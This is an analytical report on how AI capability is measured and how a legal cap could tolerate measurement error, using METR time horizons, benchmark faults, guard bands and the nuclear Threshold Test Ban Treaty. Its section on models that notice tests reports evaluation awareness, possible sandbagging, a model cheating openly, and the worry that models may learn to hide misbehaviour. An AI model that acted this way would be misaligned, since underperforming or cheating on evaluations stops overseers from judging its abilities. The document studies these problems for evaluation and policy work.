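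METR has also tried a measure without a ceiling, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which METR priced at about $2,500. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from an entry that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300.

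Nobody can get full marks in such a contest, so it remains useful for comparing strong models for longer. But METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Its careful checks also showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. An expenditure horizon also covers only the contest on which METR measures it.

METR's most thorough recent investigation covered a company rather than a single model. Between 12 August and 29 October, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI had accelerated the company's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the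 use of AI but is very unsure of that number.

METR had 11 weeks of inside access but could not settle whether Anthropic had reached the sustained doubling it watches for, because METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above it. METR thought the index it used might overstate the gains, because its tasks are easy to check. Outsiders can't judge this, since Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful.

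### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, or harness. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers could not use.

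The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. An inspector enforcing a cap has more reason to use the 99.9% that the model scored with better software, because OpenAI's customers and anyone who stole the model would use the best software they could find. Even that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later write a better harness.

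Which of two models scores higher can also depend on the harness. In November, researchers from several organisations published ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Meta's Muse Wonder Full completed 56% of the tasks in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, so it would have exceeded a 50% cap only when tested in Pi.

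Overall, the choice of model affected ShellBench scores more than the choice of harness did, but the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones. An inspector could test each model in several harnesses and keep the best score, which would multiply the cost. ShellBench used five harnesses but did not test the private software inside some of the companies' consumer products.

### Faults in the tests

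Many well-known benchmarks contain wrong answers or unfair marking. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that people had already checked once. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores, but this may not cancel out the effect of the faulty tests.

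Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Specialists wrote the problems, so the number of errors shows how hard it is to write reliable questions at that level.

Faulty questions distort scores most at the top of a scale. A weak model fails a hard question whether or not the marking is correct, so the fault barely affects its score. A strong model gets most of the fair questions right, so faulty ones may account for a large share of its remaining failures. If 5% of the questions are faulty, a model with a true success rate of 98% could score 93%, and a regulator with a limit at 95% would approve it.

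Faulty tasks are also one reason METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, which would be useful to anyone who needs to know what a model can do reliably. The model would have to complete about 300 tasks of similar length without a failure for a tester to be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. A few broken tasks would ruin the measurement.

### Abilities that testers miss

Even with a fair test and a good harness, elicitation can fail because of poor prompts, too little running time or refusals. METR guards against the first two with its practice tasks and its check on the computing budget. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

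The testers' budget can also affect the measurement. METR allowed up to $10,000 for each run in its speed contest. The OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most heavily now spend about $23,000 a day on them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An inspector with a smaller budget than the model's real users may never see what the model does for those users.

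People may also find ways to improve the model after the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much already-trained models improve with techniques such as better prompting, tools and extra fine-tuning. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. METR's template calls for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so one good technique could make a test result out of date.

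An inspector can allow for later improvements by leaving a margin below the limit, as Heim and Koessler suggested for compute, but can estimate the size of that margin only from past techniques. If people have already downloaded a model when an enhancement takes it over the limit, the developer can do nothing about their copies.

### From test scores to the world

The errors described so far concern measuring how well a model does in a test, but a regulator also wants to know whether the model could do the same thing outside the test. A randomised trial published in 2026 examined this directly in biology. Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. About half could use leading AI models, and the others had only the internet. Those models did well on written biology tests, which might suggest that the first group would do much better.

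Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have raised the success rate substantially or lowered it somewhat.

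The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable, and about people who already have some training. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed even a fairly large benefit. An inspector who needed a clearer answer would have to recruit many more people and wait months for the result, while the developer held back a model that competitors might soon overtake.

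A similar gap appears in AI research, where companies can compare test scores with their own work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI estimates its agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, without human intervention. That was up from 23% and 13% in March, but 46% at two to four hours still looks far below what a time horizon of a working week would imply.

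METR's way of measuring task length probably explains much of the difference. Its testers, like new hires, don't know the project, so they take longer than experienced staff. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a task that takes METR's testers 40 hours would take an experienced OpenAI researcher about four, and the two measurements would nearly agree.

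Naam, a commentator who thinks the charts mislead people about the pace of AI, finds a larger gap at an 80% success rate. From the companies' data, he estimates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from the Epoch index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If a tenfold difference in working speed explained part of this gap, a gap of three to four times would remain. The exact ratios are doubtful because they depend on an extrapolation from the index and on his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks. But METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

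Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, is harsher and thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, METR's tasks don't involve working with other agents, and they rarely penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

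These are good reasons not to convert a time horizon into a number of jobs that AI could do, but weaker reasons to ignore it when comparing models, since the same unrealistic tasks can still show which model is better at software. An inspector choosing a limit could use the models' record at real work, but the companies own most of that record, and it exists only after their staff have started using the model.

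### Models that notice the test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same in a test as elsewhere, which may not hold if it recognises the test. In one experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed it suspected a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training.

OpenAI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In June, METR had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. These observations come mostly from what models write while they work. A model could notice a test without writing about it, so the true rates of evaluation awareness may be higher.

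A model that knows it is being tested may still do its best, so awareness alone does not make its score wrong. Awareness might even raise the score of a model that tries hard in tests. The measurement fails if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms, and repeating the test would not help if the model sandbagged each time.

Better behaviour in tests is hard to interpret for the same reason. Sol's cheating somewhat reassured METR, because the model cheated openly and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR wrote that if later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. It considers this impossible to check in an ordinary test before release, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. An inspector with records of a model's daily use could at least look for tasks that the model does well in daily use but badly in tests.

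### The assumptions behind a test-based limit

When a developer says that its model is safe because it failed a dangerous-capability test, the developer is making three assumptions. Whether anyone can justify them depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers state all such assumptions openly and justify them.

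| Assumption about an existing model | Danger from people who misuse it | Danger from a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps justifiable with expert help, but hard if the attacker is a state | Much harder to justify, because the model may notice ways that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable if evaluators understand the danger as well as attackers do | Unclear how to justify, because the model may not need the tested skill |
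| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable if evaluators have more access than users do | Unclear how to justify, because evaluators must get close to the model's true limit |

Evaluators of misuse can compare how much they get out of a model with how much the people they are worried about could. If the evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public can only use a monitored service, they will probably get more out of the model than a criminal could. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model. Evaluators can't make this comparison when the concern is a model acting on its own.

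Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for developers who use today's tests to decide whether the next model will be safe. Three apply the earlier assumptions to future models and their warning signs, with more uncertainty. Two more are that a dangerous model would need precursor skills, like those Apollo Research wants to track, and would show them in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify either. Another is that forecasts of the next model's abilities are accurate, but when they wrote in 2024, nobody had a track record to show this.

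The last assumption is that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including compute, data, design and training methods. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible if the law makes developers report honestly.

Under their proposal, developers would publish the assumptions with their justifications, except where this would help an attacker, and outside experts would review them. Development would stop if the tests showed too high a risk or if the justifications were inadequate. They would still want developers to run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, since the results can reveal a danger, but a developer could not use those results to argue that its model was safe.

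A regulator that applied this rule strictly today would probably halt work on any model that might be dangerous on its own, because the table has no adequate justification for that case. Their employer wants that outcome anyway, and people who think such danger is remote would set a lower standard of proof. But the measurements since 2024 have done little to weaken the argument. METR could not find a reliable upper limit for Mythos Preview, and its three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20.

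A cap on general capability would remove one of these assumptions. Inspectors would not have to think of every way a model could do harm, because the law would limit the ability itself. But they would need an agreed set of tasks that represents general ability, which is no easier to justify, and they would still have to show that the model had performed as well as it could on those tasks.

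## How much measurement error a cap can tolerate

A regulator can enforce a cap with an imperfect test if it knows roughly how far off the test may be and has decided which mistake it would rather make. Laboratories that check food, wastewater and scales against legal limits have standard rules for doing this.

### Guard bands

The usual reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international organisation for measurement law. It uses a tolerance limit for the true value, which nobody can observe directly, and an acceptance limit for the instrument reading. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band.

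If an inspector passes every reading up to the limit, the verdict on a reading exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Leaving a gap, called a guard band, between the limit and the highest reading that passes means that fewer illegal samples pass but more legal ones fail. Metrologists call this guarded acceptance. Suppose a factory may discharge water with at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, and the laboratory's readings have a standard uncertainty of 0.5 nanograms. If the laboratory passes only water that reads 9 or less, which is two standard uncertainties below the limit, each sample it passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

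Police use guarded rejection, which puts the guard band on the other side of the limit. In OIML's example, a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and officers want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, so they act only on readings of 107 or more. If drivers had to prove to the same standard that they were within the limit, they would need a reading of no more than about 94. The two thresholds differ only because the burden of proof moves from the police to the driver. ControlAI would put that burden on AI developers, so its cap calls for guarded acceptance.

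A guard band allows for errors in the reading, whereas the safety factor that Miotti wants keeps the legal limit away from the point of failure, which nobody knows for AI. A regulator could therefore calculate how far below a cap a reading must be without knowing whether the cap was safe. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision.

OIML's method also requires the item to have a single measurable quantity with an essentially unique true value, and the inspector to have already corrected the known systematic errors. Measurements of general capability may not meet these conditions. A time horizon comes closer than most measures of AI, so it can serve as an example.

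### A cap at 40 hours

Suppose a law forbids any AI system with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, at a 50% success rate. METR's reading for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and the upper end of its interval was 55 hours, about 3.4 times the reading. If the true horizon may be that much higher than the reading, the highest reading a regulator can accept is 40 ÷ (55/16), or about 11.6 hours. The regulator divides by the ratio instead of subtracting a fixed number of hours because METR's errors grow roughly in proportion to the reading.

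A system that passes on the day of the test may exceed the cap before the next one. If inspectors check every six months and horizons double every four months, a horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8, between checks. Dividing 11.6 hours by 2.8 gives about 4 hours, so to enforce a 40-hour cap, the regulator would have to halt development at a reading of about 4 hours. By METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed 4 hours in November 2025.

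The calculation treats METR's 16 hours as a best estimate, although METR gave it as a minimum. It also accepts a 2.5% chance that the true horizon is above the upper end of the interval, which is meant to leave out 2.5% at each end. A commenter in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggested a narrower interval of about one standard deviation, which would raise the accepted chance to 16%. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, using that interval would raise the highest acceptable reading from 11.6 to about 21 hours.

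The growth factor assumes that the tested system improves as fast as the best new models do. If the law forbade further training between checks, the system could improve only through better tools and prompts, and the regulator could use a smaller factor. The factor also assumes smooth growth. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis based on Epoch AI's index, estimated that horizons had doubled almost three times in the two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This implied a horizon of 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval, so the estimate was probably too high. A jump that size right after a check would raise a system's horizon from 11.6 hours to 84.

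Intervals were narrower for models with shorter horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, and the upper end of the interval is 480 minutes, or 2.2 times the estimate. In Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.6 is five times the estimate. The table repeats the calculation with each ratio.

| Model that supplies the ratio | Reading and upper end | Ratio | Highest acceptable reading on the day | With six months of growth |
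|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 and 8 hours | 2.2 | 17.8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 and 13.6 hours | 2.3 | 17.4 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 and 55 hours | 3.4 | 11.6 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 and 60.6 hours | 5.1 | 7.9 hours | 2.8 hours |

The GPT-5 row's limit of 17.8 hours is too high, because its ratio of 2.2 comes from a reading of less than 4 hours and METR's intervals widen as models solve more of its hard tasks. A better rule would pass a system only if the upper end of its own interval is below 40 hours. GPT-5.2 would pass and Opus 4.6 would fail. GPT-5.6 Sol would be right at the limit, with an upper end of 40 hours, if METR counts its cheating as failure, and would fail under the other two ways of scoring it. Allowing for six months of growth as well would lower the limit to about 14 hours, and GPT-5.2 would pass by half an hour.

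According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not directly confirm a 40-hour horizon. The guard band partly solves this problem, because the regulator has to decide at readings of about 3 to 18 hours, where METR does have tasks. But METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

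### Errors that the interval leaves out

METR's intervals cover error from the sample of tasks, but not from the choice of curve fitted to the results. The usual curve depends heavily on how models do on very easy tasks, and METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. That error would be safe for a cap, because the official reading would be too high. But alternative curves raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, so a system with an official reading of 10 hours might really be at 20. A cap based on the 80% horizon would therefore need a wider guard band.

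METR's estimates also change when it improves its tests. When it enlarged its test suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Under a three-hour cap, GPT-5 would have gone from legal to illegal without anybody changing the model. A law could prevent this by specifying one version of the test, but inspectors would then have to keep using that version even when they knew a newer one was better.

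Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. A researcher at METR (2026) reported that they were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. A system at the 40-hour limit in software might have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour on those screen-based tasks. No guard band can correct for this difference, because both measurements may be accurate. Lawmakers would have to specify which kind of work the cap covers.

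### Error counted in months

A gap of 40 hours between the two ends of an interval means more for a weak model than for a strong one, so intervals are easier to compare when converted into months of progress. Mythos Preview's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that covers about 11 months of progress. The model's true horizon could be about four months behind its 16-hour reading on the trend, or about seven months ahead of it. GPT-5's interval, from 117 to 480 minutes, covers about 8 months of progress, and that of Opus 4.6 covers about 14.

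With a test this uncertain, the choice of who has the burden of proof moves the halt by the same 11 months. If the developer has to prove that its system is legal, the test result must be no more than 11.6 hours. If the regulator has to prove that the system is illegal, the lower end of the interval must be above 40 hours, which requires a result of about 75 hours.

The guard band, a ratio of 3.4, is equivalent to about 7 months of progress. With the six months between checks added, the regulator would have to stop developers about 13 months before the leading models reached the cap. This lead time would be the same for a cap at 10 hours or at 100, as long as the ratio and the pace of progress stayed the same. Doubling the cap to 80 hours would postpone the halt by only four months.

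In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate a horizon grows fourfold in six months, and the highest acceptable reading in the Mythos Preview example would fall from 4.1 to 2.8 hours. Monthly checks would raise the limit to 9.8 hours if the doubling time were four months, but METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so its testers would spend up to half of every month on a single system.

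Better tests would also help. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was 4.4 times the reading with the old suite and 2.3 times with the larger one. Before any allowance for growth, a 40-hour cap would therefore allow a reading of 9 hours with the old suite and 17 hours with the larger one. In this case, adding tasks gave METR nearly four more months of room under the cap.

Comparing two models is somewhat easier than measuring one, because both do well or badly on many of the same tasks. The METR researcher said the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", but still saw little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A cap defined by a named reference model would still need a guard band, though a narrower one.

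### Who pays for a wrong verdict

In OIML's terms, the consumer's risk is that an inspector accepts an illegal item, and the producer's risk is that an inspector rejects a legal one. Under a cap on AI, a developer whose legal system fails the test loses the money it spent on training and the income from selling the system. Its customers lose a useful tool, and companies in countries without a cap may take its business. Most of these losses are temporary, because inspectors can test the system again with better tasks and approve it.

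When inspectors pass an illegal system, the harm falls largely on people who had no part in the decision, who might be the victims of a cyberattack or, if MIRI's researchers are right about superintelligence, everyone alive. Buyers and sellers often agree to use no guard band and share the risk of mistakes, provided the measurement is accurate enough for both. The people a dangerous AI system would harm have made no such agreement with its developer.

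A regulator can decide how much risk to accept by comparing the harm from each kind of error. Let p be the chance that a system is over the cap, H the harm from wrongly passing it, and F the loss from wrongly failing it. Passing the system is better if p × H is less than (1 − p) × F. At the edge of the guard band, p is 2.5%, so a regulator that accepts this chance implicitly treats H as about 39 times as large as F. If it thinks H is a thousand times as large, p must be no more than about 0.1%. On the bell-curve assumption, the highest acceptable reading for Mythos Preview's test would then be 5.7 hours, or about 2 hours allowing for six months of growth.

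That last figure is doubtful, because the extremes of a bell curve rarely describe real errors well. People who think H could be the whole human future would set p so low that no reading would pass, so they may as well propose a fixed ban, as MIRI does with its limit on compute. A guard band is most useful to people who consider the harm large but finite.

The number of mistakes also depends on how capable developers try to make their systems. Measurement error would seldom change a verdict if most systems were far below the cap. But companies compete to offer the most capable system the law allows, so their models would probably cluster just below the acceptance limit, where verdicts are least reliable.

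The burden of proof also affects whether developers want better tests. Under guarded acceptance, a developer gains from paying for new tasks, because a narrower uncertainty interval raises the highest score its model is allowed. Under guarded rejection, it gains from an imprecise test, because the regulator cannot act until it is sure the model exceeds the cap.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

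Governments have enforced a numerical limit with uncertain instruments before. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The head of the American arms control agency had first recommended 75 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine's article on the politics of verification.

Each side estimated the yield of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, a seismologist measures the size of a wave, corrects it for distance, and converts it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known yield. Detecting a 150-kiloton explosion and telling it from an earthquake were easy, but *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*,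 a conference paper, calls estimating the yield "remarkably contentious".

The formula came mainly from explosions in Nevada, where the hot, partly molten rock beneath the test site absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so an explosion there looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about how large the correction should be. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failure to account properly for the geology had led to overestimates of Soviet yields and false accusations of cheating.

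Officials often described the remaining error as a factor of two, meaning that if a test measured 150 kilotons, the true yield had a 95% chance of being between 75 and 300. The Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that such a test could really be twice the legal limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported sceptics' view that this uncertainty made the treaty basically unverifiable.

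The Office of Technology Assessment thought this misleading. A single 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low was about one in 1,600, and for three it was one in 64,000. A government that wanted to cheat also had to consider that a 300-kiloton test might measure 450. It could not rely on random error to hide a violation, because it could not know in advance which way the error would go. A mistake in the correction for geology was more serious, since it would shift every reading the same way.

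The Reagan administration nevertheless reported in March 1987 that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. Statistical studies, including one at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with observing the limit. A country testing at exactly the limit would often seem to break it. The Office calculated that if the Soviet Union tested 20 devices at 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would measure 225 or more.

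In practice, a reading slightly above the treaty's limit was not treated as a violation. The Office compared a reading of 160 kilotons to driving 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, which police ignore. It thought a reading would have to reach about 180 to 190 to show that a violation was likely. The two countries also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for talks about them. Under guarded acceptance with a factor-of-two error, neither country could have tested anything that measured above 75 kilotons.

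In 1974 American officials accepted a factor of two as the measurement error, but by 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3. That was the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, a method it was promoting, which measured how quickly the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole beside the bomb. Many people thought the administration had chosen the standard to suit the method. A law that required "adequate" tests of AI without giving a figure would invite the same argument, with developers and regulators each favouring the test that suited them.

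The dispute eased when the two sides measured explosions together. The Soviet Union proposed calibrating the test sites in July 1987, talks opened that November, and each country's scientists visited the other's site in January 1988. Later that year, scientists from both countries measured one explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, more than 16 years after they signed it. Both countries had said throughout that they would observe the limit.

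This is encouraging for people who want a cap on AI, since two rivals kept to a limit for years while arguing about a factor-of-two error. By the Office's estimate, newer seismic methods would have cut that error to a factor of about 1.5, and calibration could bring it down to 1.3. Combining three independent methods that each err by a factor of two also reduces the error to a factor of 1.5. By the same arithmetic, three independent tests of AI that each err by a factor of 3.4 would give a combined factor of about 2, and a 40-hour cap would allow a reading of nearly 20 hours. The tests would have to be independent, though, and three sets of software tasks marked automatically in the same way would share many of their errors.

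### Where the comparison fails

An explosion releases a definite amount of energy, and scientists could calibrate the seismic formula with explosions whose energy they had measured independently. No AI system's general capability is known independently of the kind of tests that need calibrating. The nearest equivalent is to time more people on long tasks, which would improve the measure of task length but not show whether the tasks represent general capability.

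AI capability is hardest to measure in the strongest systems, whereas explosions were hardest to monitor when they were small. A country could hope to hide only a small explosion, for instance by setting it off in a large salt cavity to muffle the waves, and nearly all experts agreed that this would not work above 10 kilotons. Tests have too few tasks hard enough for the strongest AI systems, which are also the most likely to recognise a test and underperform. Underperformance shifts readings in one direction, as the geology of Kazakhstan did, but the size of the error may change from one model to the next.

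Random error protected the test ban because every illegal explosion was another chance to be caught, but a developer could benefit from random error if the law let it keep submitting versions of a system until one passed. Suppose each of 20 illegal versions has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes, and the developer can then release that one. Versions of the same system would share many errors, which would lower the figure, but a regulator would still need to limit resubmissions or average the results.

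A cap on AI could not easily include an allowance for slight breaches. One nuclear test at 170 kilotons would have given a country little military advantage, and the test destroyed the bomb. A developer can keep using an AI system that has exceeded a cap, and a thief can copy it. Anyone who believes a single such system could be catastrophic would reject an allowance of one or two breaches a year.

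The Office of Technology Assessment suggested tightening the nuclear test ban in stages. Governments would start with a limit they could already monitor with confidence, then lower it as they built a better network of seismic stations and gained experience. AI regulators would have to do the opposite. Their tests work better on weaker systems, so they would have to start with a low limit to enforce it with confidence, then raise it as the tests improved. The greatest sacrifice would therefore come at the start, when regulators would have the least evidence to justify it.

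## Who is working on better capability measurement

How soon regulators could raise a low cap would depend on how quickly researchers improved the tests. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals to improve them. Many AI policies are if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to do something, such as pausing training, if its system reaches a capability threshold. People who disagree about the pace of AI can all support such a promise, because the developer doesn't have to act until its system reaches the threshold. But these commitments depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy doubted that testing was mature enough.

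Open Philanthropy saw three obstacles to better measurement. Tests of dangerous abilities were too easy, and some covered only an early step towards the danger. Researchers did not know how abilities grow with a model's size, how one ability relates to another, or how much a model could improve after a test through better prompts, tools and further training. Outside evaluators also had too little access to models, and tighter security at the companies would make access harder. Open Philanthropy offered grants of about $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

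The funder wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk as well as rule it out, so that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could do serious harm. The tasks in these tests would probably have to challenge the world's best experts and take them days. The funder preferred tests of particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of the general skills behind them, such as programming. Its preferred tests help people who want to limit one ability at a time, but capping general capability requires work that the funder ranked lower. The funder would still pay for research on general capabilities if the results might carry over to dangerous ones.

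In November 2023, Open Philanthropy opened an earlier round of grants for tests of AI agents. Government institutes in Britain and the United States used several of the resulting tests to examine new models before release. One was LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills. Just over a year after the round opened, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

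### Harder tests for the strongest models

METR does the best-known work on harder tests. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists plans to find better predictors of the abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, build tools to measure those abilities as they grow, and learn how benchmark scores relate to models' real-world abilities.

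The time-horizon update of November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks, is the clearest progress on measurement tools. Sayash Kapoor, who would oppose a cap even if people could measure capability perfectly, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed, Newsroom America reports. But Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so the time-horizon chart can lag behind the models companies use internally.

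Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. That is a lot for a nonprofit but little for the AI industry. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Finding qualified people may be harder than finding money. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, and Business Standard reports that METR's most immediate concern is the slow growth in the number of capable evaluators.

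Outsiders are checking METR's statistics. METR's method treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although that time may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, so a model with an official horizon of 10 hours would have one of about 13 to 15 hours. If the official horizons are too low, a system over the cap could be allowed. If METR's testers were unusually fast or slow as a group, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

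AI wrote nearly all the code for that analysis, so someone else should repeat it. ErnestScribbler also asked METR for data to check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could also change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian, the Berkeley statisticians who found the flat stretch in METR's curve, recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as testers add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues published diagnostics and robustness checks with their update.

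Governments also have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute developed Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and Open Philanthropy encouraged its applicants to use it. The institute also publishes research questions for academics, including how to give partial marks for long tasks and whether evaluators can divide a dangerous ability into parts and track each one. Its American counterpart was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Institute for Progress wants it to draw up thresholds for automated AI research.

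Both belong to an international network that governments agreed to set up at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, partly to share information about capability evaluation. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together to learn how differences in method change the results. The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

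### Scales and indices

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI examined how widely its finding of faster progress applies. The three measures that show acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, subjects that companies have concentrated on and where computers can check the answers. Epoch did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, where models solve unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, but it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models and could have missed a modest change. A cap on a general index would inherit this bias towards subjects that are easy to mark.

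AI companies have begun to make their own versions of Epoch's index. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic relied partly on Anthropic's version, the AECI. A regulator could not assume that a point on a company's private index equals a point on Epoch's.

José Hernández-Orallo, who works in Valencia and Cambridge, and his colleagues are trying to replace such an index with fixed scales for separate abilities. Their next step is a finer rubric for the hardest questions. Their work is also relevant to an open question from Open Philanthropy about how well simple measures of a few abilities predict performance on complicated tasks.

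### Prediction from a shared score

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the only author covered here who wants his measure used to set limits on development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that later techniques harness that intelligence. He therefore wants developers to compare perplexity, or its logarithm, the loss.

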